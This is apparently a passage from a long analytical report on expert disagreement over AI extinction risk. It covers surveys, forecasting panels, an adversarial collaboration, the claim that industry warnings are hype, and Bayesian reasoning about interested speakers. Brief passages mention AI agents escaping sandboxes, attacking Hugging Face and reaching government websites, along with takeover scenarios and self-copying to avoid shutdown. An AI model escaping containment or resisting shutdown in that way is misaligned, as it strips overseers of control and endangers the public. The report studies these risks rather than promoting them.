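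If more than half of the respondents gave at least 10%, the median was at least 10%. The median in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) was 5%, the same as in 2016, so concern seems to have doubled. Some of that rise may come from the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey had four slightly different questions about outcomes like extinction, and one of them produced a median of 10%.

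A median also hides disagreement, because it is only the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Suppose that 49 researchers out of 100 say there is no risk, two say 5%, and 49 say 50%. The median is 5%, the same as if all 100 had said 5%. In the 2023 survey the mean was more than three times the median, which shows that a minority gave very high answers. A minister who hears only that "the typical researcher says 5%" won't know about this minority.

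The results of the two 2024 surveys differ mostly because of how the questions were framed. AI Impacts named a catastrophe and asked for its probability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that approach after the previous survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They instead asked respondents to describe their single greatest worry in their own words, and the most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). But this can't measure how likely respondents think extinction is, because a researcher might put the chance at 10% and still worry more about a harm that is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control", which another 4% named, separately from existential risk.

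Both surveys' results depend on who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis includes 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. If researchers with strong views on AI risk are more likely to answer, or less likely because they are tired of such surveys, the results will be biased, and a larger sample would not correct that.

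*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large self-selection bias could be. It reports answers to almost the same extinction question from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the audience was not a sample of experts and AI had advanced between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues did try to measure and limit this kind of bias in their survey.

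### A panel that keeps being surprised

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly to see whether they change their minds. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, and it also surveys "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For the spring 2026 round, it defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates show how unsure a typical panellist is, but little about how much the panellists differ from one another.

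When experts predict what most of a panel will agree on, they are partly predicting their colleagues' opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, when they had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* and its report after a critic pointed out the difference.

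The panel has tended to underestimate short-term AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set was small, and 33% meant five problems solved. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before that survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

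Surprises like these changed people's views slightly. The institute asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people stayed within one level of their first answer. The spring round came before METR's study of Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show how experts reacted to the most alarming events of the year.

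A better record of predicting benchmark scores would not necessarily show who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Someone may predict the scores accurately but think they mean less than others do.

### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree because they haven't listened to each other, a long conversation should help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some reason to hope so, because it found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried such a conversation in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which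 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they differed.

The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in the field, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each side also looked for *cruxes*, questions expected to be answered by about 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term danger.

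| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They were less worried partly because they expected governments to respond.

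Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The next few years weren't the main point of disagreement. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

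Much of the disagreement was about how fast the world would change after powerful AI arrives. Both groups gave it roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates were much closer for the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over a thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. In making these forecasts, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

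The study has clear limits. It involved only 22 people, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for it, helped find the concerned participants. Most of the sceptics were good general forecasters rather than AI scientists like LeCun. The study defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left billions of people alive, with a working economy, would not have counted.

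For governments, the sceptics' views on policy matter more than the gap in the forecasts. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. People whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold may therefore agree that a government should act, even if they would disagree about how much it should give up to do so.

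### The worried

Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio also began warning about AI that year, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as 20%. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton said in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. A control method that demonstrably worked on a system more capable than its operators would therefore be strong evidence against this worry, while good behavior in tests would be weaker evidence.

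Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an "AI takeover" from the first lecture. In such a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

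Christiano's estimates are easy to confuse with one another:

- The chance of a takeover within a year is about 10%, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports.
- Over three years it is close to 50% if the companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
- The chance that a superintelligence *able* to overthrow the government will exist within a year is one in three, if nothing slows development. This figure comes from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

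If all three estimates assume the same conditions, Christiano thinks that such a system, once built, would have a bit less than a one-in-three chance of taking over within the year. Years earlier he had spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level, so the November estimates are alarming mainly because AI now seems so close to that level.

Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the technology midway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano's forecast is unusually easy to test because it covers only three years. Better security and a more promising method of control should also lower the forecast, since Christiano thinks no single current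 approach has better than even odds of working.

*AI 2027* is among the few forecasts tied to a public measurement. The 2025 scenario describes an American company that automates its own research and, in one of two endings, loses control of the resulting AI. In a 2026 update, the group behind the scenario, AI Futures Project, shortened its estimates of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his to 4.5. They cited a revised version of METR's test and results from newer models. At Kokotajlo's new rate, task length grows eightfold in a year instead of about four and a half times. A lasting slowdown in that trend would count against the forecast, but it would be much weaker evidence about Kokotajlo's belief that AI has about an 80% chance of killing everyone.

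Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was already concerned, also changed his view during 2026. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) cites recent events and Christiano's interview as reasons to think that enormous changes may be months rather than years away.

### The unconvinced

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, over decades, because a new method has to become a useful product and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that intelligence is different from power. A very capable system can do only what people give it the access and authority to do, so auditing, monitoring and ordinary computer security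 can control it. They would rather make society resilient than confine AI to a few companies, because confining it could create a single point of failure.

This argument is much stronger than a claim that AI doesn't work. High scores or faster research inside one company do little to refute it, but rapid adoption in high-stakes work with little human supervision would be evidence against it. The attack on Hugging Face poses a different problem for the argument, because OpenAI was still testing those agents and slow adoption could not have protected anyone from them.

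Narayanan and Kapoor have also written a joint article with several of the *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that a very strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree about how likely that is, but governments could start watching without settling the question.

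LeCun doubts the technology itself. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's view that large language models, which learn mainly from text, are a dead end. LeCun left Meta to build "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, automated research on language models will reach a limit that more effort cannot remove. Other researchers shared his doubt before the advances of 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

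The incidents of 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. LeCun blamed them on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which companies test agents (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*), and said that Amodei doesn't understand cybersecurity (Edwards, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun*). LeCun has a point, because a properly sealed environment would have prevented the attack. But to escape, an agent needs both a way out and a tendency to use it, and better sandboxes deal only with the way out. By LeCun's own argument, the strongest evidence against it would be language models that carried out long, original research with little human help. METR's finding that AI assistance was probably speeding up Anthropic's work is a step in that direction, though people were still guiding the agents. Both LeCun and Amodei also have a commercial interest in their positions, since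 LeCun's business is based on the theory and the danger of AI is part of Amodei's.

### What governments are told

Two international bodies now have the job of summarising the science for governments. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, with staff support from Britain's AI Security Institute and the Quebec institute Mila. The report's advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the panel provides only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. According to its disclaimer, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a synthesis of existing research and does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments behind it.

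The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement by setting out the range of opinion. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. This is fair to everyone and keeps Bengio's own alarm from passing as a consensus. But it leaves officials to decide how much weight each group deserves, which is what non-specialists find hardest.

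The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary, which the Assembly wanted to be relevant to policy but not to recommend any. Both bodies can therefore tell governments how much experts disagree about the pace of progress and the danger. Neither has a mandate to advise whether to slow AI development or who should do it, even though people who disagree about the danger sometimes agree on what to do next.

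## Why are company leaders' warnings called hype?

The most prominent warnings of 2026 came from companies that sell AI, one of which, Anthropic, was also about to sell its own shares. Many commentators called the warnings hype. The term covers three separate accusations: that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from harm AI already does, or seeking rules that would shut out competitors.

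### Advertising, distraction and capture

The argument that the warnings are advertising starts with the enormous sums invested in AI. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that only the most powerful technology in history could justify those sums. Warning that AI could wipe out civilisation also suggests to customers that it can handle routine work such as office email. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and a sincere warning can still work as a sales pitch, "intentional or not".

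Some people who advise investors agree. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several of them about the warnings two days before Amodei published his essay. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence reasoned that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, making once-optional spending compulsory. He said of the publicity, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". An IPO roadshow is the tour on which a company promotes its shares before first selling them to the public.

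The timing of the warnings is also consistent with hype. Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering a few days before its June report on recursive self-improvement, and that Amodei's essay appeared as the offering approached. The company went public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. But Anthropic warns so often that any filing date would have fallen close to a warning. Altman made the advertising charge himself before he joined the calls to slow down, comparing Anthropic's marketing to threatening people with a bomb and then offering them a $100 million shelter.

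The charge that these warnings distract from present harms is older than the charge that they are advertising. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". After Coxon's resignation, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made both charges. Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press was missing a deadlier problem, which is that the agencies responsible for protecting the American public no longer function. The website Flux suggests that AI companies point to a hypothetical threat because doing so takes "far less sacrifice" than dealing with the harm and costs they are causing now.

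Researchers have experimentally tested only one of these charges, that warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not change that. This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about the newspapers and legislatures Bode was complaining about, where space and time are limited.

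"Regulatory capture" means that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Matt Stoller, a critic of corporate monopolies, argued that letting AI's builders decide how it is governed was a more immediate danger than the machines. A website reposted his piece as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued similarly, from a libertarian position, that fear of superintelligence was making AI more consolidated and less transparent.

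Critics allege regulatory capture partly because auditors, evaluators and lawyers cost roughly the same whatever a developer's size, so a frontier developer can easily afford a rule that would ruin a start-up. A limit on the pace of progress also tends to preserve the current ranking of developers, and Anthropic was near the top. Later events gave the critics more material. The White House accord left six companies to set standards together, and Hashim thought the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating could make a dangerous release harder to stop. According to Huxiu, Musk proposed that leading companies test one another's models before release, which would give rivals a say over each other's products and might keep the government out. Still, a rule can both protect the public and suit the largest companies, so evidence of capture doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

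All three charges are more credible because the companies keep building AI models. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train stronger models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. When Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, Musk's company had just finished one stage of training Grok 4.8 and was starting the next.

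### Alexander's reply

Amodei answered the charge that his warnings are marketing in June. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) quotes him as saying that he talks about possible remedies in every interview, but that people see only three-second clips on social media. He was mostly defending his predictions about job losses. His answer shows that he wants more than attention, but a company seeking favourable rules would also propose remedies.

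Alexander made a fuller defence in October, calling all of these stories "clearly false" for three reasons. One is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' latest survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and points to Hinton, Bengio and the many people who have left AI companies to raise the alarm.

This refutes any claim that the companies invented the danger. The claim that academics are "just as worried" is harder to support, because the survey did not compare them with company staff, and in the 2025 interviews academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers were. The surveyed academics also answered in 2024, about AI in general, so they were not endorsing Amodei's fear of what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months.

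Alexander's second reason is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a discussion, with a 62-page transcript, of how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. The plan Amodei published in 2026 is recognisably the same idea. Huxiu, which is otherwise cynical about everyone involved, notes that Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, before he founded any AI company.

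The best part of the reply is that a share offering in 2026 can't explain a belief someone held in 2013. But this only shows that the belief is sincere, which some critics already granted. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, wrote that the September warnings were more than marketing and that the insiders "do believe what they are saying", but he saw no reason for anyone else to believe it. He also wrote that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the rationalist movement, an intellectual scene with a long-standing interest in superintelligence. If so, a hundred worried insiders may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss in this way, because they spent decades building the technology before they became alarmed. A long-held belief also doesn't explain why a company publishes a warning in a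 particular week, or why it prefers one set of rules to another.

The third reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Some evidence supports this. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. The president then attacked Amodei by name, and customers sued over the proposed slowdown. But Singh thought the same talk was good for business, at least in the short term, and executives sometimes adopt plans that backfire. The argument is weakest against Serazio, whose version of the advertising charge doesn't require a plot.

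Alexander therefore refutes the claim that the warnings are fabricated, but not the milder charge that the companies benefit from some of what they say, so their statements prove little. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept both points in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They propose a "fourth camp" of people who think that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and also that AI may kill everyone.

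### How far to believe an interested speaker

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief given new evidence, shows how someone in that fourth camp should reason. They should compare how likely insiders would be to give this warning if the danger were real with how likely they would be to give it if it were not. The strength of the warning as evidence depends only on the ratio between the two.

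Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief in the danger. Insiders would warn 90% of the time if it were real and, because warnings are good for business or because insiders are prone to alarm, 60% of the time if it were not. The new belief is

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.14, or about 14%.

Now suppose that insiders do something that hurts them, which they would do 50% of the time if the danger were real and only 5% of the time if it were not. Belief then rises to about 53%. It may help to imagine 1,000 possible worlds, in 100 of which the danger is real:

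| What the listener observes | Worlds where the danger is real | Worlds where it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Insiders warn | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Insiders take the costly act | 50 | 45 | 53% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI executives would warn of a danger that didn't exist, and a listener who assumed 20% instead of 60% would put the chance that the danger is real at 33%.

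The example does show that a motive for giving a warning doesn't refute it. A warning from someone who stands to gain from it is weak evidence, but it is still evidence of danger. It would be evidence against the danger only if insiders were *more* likely to warn when there was nothing to fear. Repeated warnings don't help much. Two independent warnings of this kind would raise belief in the danger to 20%, but two executives with the same investors, friends and reading list are not independent.

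### Acts that cost something

An act like the one in the table is a *costly signal*. It is more believable than words because someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by doing it. Three kinds have been prominent in the argument over AI.

The charge that warnings are advertising hardly applies, most clearly, to people who resigned and gave up shares, because they have no reason to inflate the price. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions as well.

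A resignation proves that someone holds a belief strongly, but not that they know it to be true. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, according to Bode. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) trusted Anthropic's leaders no more than Coxon did, but wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen there.

A single resignation in protest is also much weaker evidence of danger than it seems. If a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.5% chance of quitting in protest over an imaginary danger, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. A sudden wave of resignations, or the departure of the people who run the safety tests, would be harder to dismiss.

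A pause in training can cost a company far more than a resignation costs one employee, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. OpenAI's September pause came after its agents had reached government websites, and a company that feared only lawsuits might well have done the same. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took up most of the computing power, so the company gave up less than the announcement suggested. Huxiu is similarly suspicious of Altman's statement that going public would be unwise for OpenAI during the current safety problems. OpenAI had lost $38.5 billion in 2025 and its growth was slowing, so it was a poor time to sell shares anyway.

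A promise to slow down if everybody else does requires even less sacrifice. The company gives up nothing until the others agree, and if they do, it keeps its position relative to them. Amodei's proposal is therefore little evidence of how worried he is. That doesn't make it a bad proposal, since collective limits may be the only kind that work.

A company that exaggerated its models' power for advertising would not want independent experts to measure it. Anthropic did give METR access, and the resulting estimate of faster progress counts against the idea that the company is making it up, though the redactions weaken that evidence. Access is stronger evidence when the evaluators choose what to examine and can publish what they find. A promise of access is weaker evidence than access itself, and Legum considered it unclear what Amodei's "employee-like access" would mean in practice.

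### Sceptics have interests too

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI models run on, and Huxiu notes that its financial forecasts depend on exponential growth in AI infrastructure. A slowdown would threaten that growth. The News International reports that Huang has said executives who make sweeping predictions about job losses have a "God complex". Suppose he would play down the danger 90% of the time if it weren't real and 80% of the time if it were. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should then lower that estimate to about 9% after hearing him play it down. If he didn't play it down, the estimate should rise to about 18%, because he would be speaking against his interest.

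Huang's own example also weakens the charge that his opponents' warnings are advertising. Shultz notes that in September Huang announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived, crediting OpenAI's newest model. An executive can evidently promote AI's power without telling customers that it might kill them, so advertising is probably not the only purpose of warnings about extinction.

LeCun has a large commercial interest, since his company is worth $3 billion by Alexander's account. But LeCun passes the test Alexander sets for Amodei, because he dismissed the danger for years before he founded the company. He worked for Meta during much of that time, so he had a commercial interest then too. Leaving a senior job to bet on his own theory does suggest that he is sincere.

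The same scrutiny applies to Musk's concerns, because his AI company trails the leaders and would benefit if they slowed down. According to Huxiu, Trump had an electoral motive for dismissing the warnings, because voters were blaming data centres for high electricity prices shortly before the midterm elections. A listener who discounts all of these people is left mainly with academics and retired pioneers, who have less to gain and disagree with one another.

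### Whom the public trusts

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 74% and 73% add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must have been in both groups. Most of those who distrusted the leaders were therefore still worried about the danger those leaders warn of. They may have formed their opinion from other sources, such as news of the summer's hacking incidents.

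The distrust doesn't seem to depend on what the executives say about danger. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an August poll in which more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. About 71% distrusted Zuckerberg, who later opposed a coordinated slowdown, while 70% distrusted Musk and 69% distrusted Altman, who both later supported one. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him.

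Which institution people trust seems to affect the policy they want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust and perceived risk were moderate to strong predictors of support for slowing AI down, but the direction of trust's effect depended on whether the institution was governmental or industrial. The study was a survey, so it can't show that a change in trust would change people's policy views.

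Experiments about environmental scientists give some idea of how audiences respond when speakers go against their own interests or take a risk. In *Values in environmental research*, people's views of a scientist depended to some extent on whether the scientist's conclusions ran against the scientist's stated values. Taking a risk was less effective. In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, neither act reduced support for oil and gas drilling. Many Americans already had settled views on drilling, and joining a protest is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up millions in shares. Even so, an act can be good evidence by Bayes' rule and still fail to persuade people.

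### Warning while building

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes how the leading AI companies look to outsiders. Some of the people who work there believe that superintelligent AI may be able to destroy the world within three years, and they are building it as fast as they can. Buterin writes that a very natural response is to wonder whether they belong to a death cult, and that an even easier one is to conclude that they don't really believe it.

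The earlier numbers show why that conclusion is tempting. A listener now knows that insiders are warning of the danger but have not stopped building. The danger is real in 90 of the worlds with a warning, and insiders keep building in half of those, or 45. It is not real in the other 540, and they keep building in 95% of those, or 513. The listener's belief that the danger is real therefore falls to 45 out of 558, or about 8%. This is slightly lower than before the warning, because the warning raised belief a little and the continued building lowered it by more. The calculation assumes that insiders who warn are just as likely as others to stop building.

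This reasoning's weak point is its assumption that sincere insiders would stop half the time. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, explains why they might not. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, regardless of what competitors do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to get as far ahead as possible, then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to do safety research. A company that stopped today would give that lead to a less careful rival.

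If sincere insiders reason this way, they might make the sacrifice only 10% of the time. The listener's belief would then be about 14%, the same as if nobody had noticed that the companies were still building. But this reasoning also makes the sacrifice less informative when someone does make it, because sincere and insincere people now behave more alike.

Buterin objects that Alexander's plan is functionally almost the same as an openly nationalistic race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to stay ahead. An official would similarly struggle to tell a sincere company following Alexander's plan from a cynical one using fear to sell software, because both build as fast as they can until the sincere one pauses to use its lead. By then the technology would be on the brink of superintelligence, and a government that had waited for this proof of sincerity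 would have very little time to act.

Meanwhile, officials can easily reply that companies that want to slow down should simply do so, as Johnson and Bessent both did in the autumn. They could give this reply without deciding whether the danger was real, but it would have been much harder to give to a company that had already stopped.

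## Does visible disagreement weaken support for action?

Voters and officials heard warnings about AI alongside reassurance from people with similar credentials. Researchers can test how this affects an audience by randomly assigning some people to see a divided picture of expert opinion and others a more united one. Random assignment separates the effect of disagreement from the effects of thin evidence and political opposition, which usually accompany it outside the laboratory. Most of these experiments concern climate change, though, and very few involve officials.

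### A few dissenters

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied how certain the science appeared. Even a small minority of sceptical scientists made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it, whatever their socioeconomic background. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes scientists almost entirely agree, so news of even slight dissent disappoints them.

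If this account is right, building more agreement among AI experts would do little to increase support for action. People told that four-fifths of experts are worried, rather than half, would still learn that some are not, and support would recover only when the sceptics were nearly silent. But people who followed the news in 2026 had already heard Hinton and LeCun contradict each other. They probably didn't assume a consensus, so one more dissenter would have had less effect on them.

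### Telling people that scientists agree

Other researchers have tried the reverse, correcting people who underestimate how far scientists agree. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden and colleagues proposed a "gateway" model in which learning that nearly all climate scientists agree makes people more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and to worry about it. Those changes then increase support for public action. Earlier evidence came mostly from one-off surveys, which can't rule out that people who already accept climate change assume scientists do too. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore tested the model with an experiment, and reading that 97% of climate scientists agree shifted people's views.

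The first link in this model is well supported. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, and found that a single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement. The evidence for the later links is weaker. Rode (2021) calls the evidence for the model mixed and notes that it tends to come from studies that question the same people before and after the message. That design can detect small changes, but it may also let people guess what the researchers hope to see.

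*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) is the largest test. Većkalov and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people, recruited mostly through social media, to a control message, the 97% message, or a longer one adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. The table gives the results for the 97% message. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the average answers of the 97% and control groups, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). The last column converts *d* into a ranking, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

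| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Of 100 people in the control group, how many the average reader of the message would outrank |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 |

A value of 50 in the last column means no effect. The message changed how people saw the experts a lot, their own beliefs a little, and the policy they wanted hardly at all. The longer message was no more effective.

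The last row supports only cautious conclusions. Participants already thought, on average, that 85% of scientists agreed, so the message could raise that estimate by only about 12 percentage points. About two-thirds had a university degree. They answered a single question about public action straight after reading one short text, and the study could not trace slower effects that might come through belief and worry. Some American studies have found that consensus messages raise support for action.

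The small starting gap also helps reconcile this result with Aklin and Urpelainen's. If people already assume that experts agree, telling them so only confirms what they thought, while telling them about dissent undermines that assumption. Many people have also made up their minds about climate change, so experts may be able to sway them more on a newer subject like AI, in either direction. But Kahan, who studies how group identity shapes beliefs about risk, questions whether any of these laboratory effects would persist outside the lab, where people hear rival messages and have political loyalties to defend.

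### Why conflict can be worse than doubt

Suppose two advisers both tell a minister that the chance of losing control of AI is between 1% and 20%. Two others give exact figures, one saying 1% and the other 20%. The minister faces the same range either way, but many people would prefer the first pair. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found across three studies that people generally preferred agreed but vague messages to conflicting ones that contained equivalent information. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. That makes some sense, because advisers who contradict each other can't both be right.

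For a minister, the loss of credibility may matter more than the discomfort. It gives an official a reason to discount the whole field, including the points its members agree on. It also puts experts at a disadvantage for being precise, since the two advisers who gave exact figures would have looked more trustworthy if they had been vaguer.

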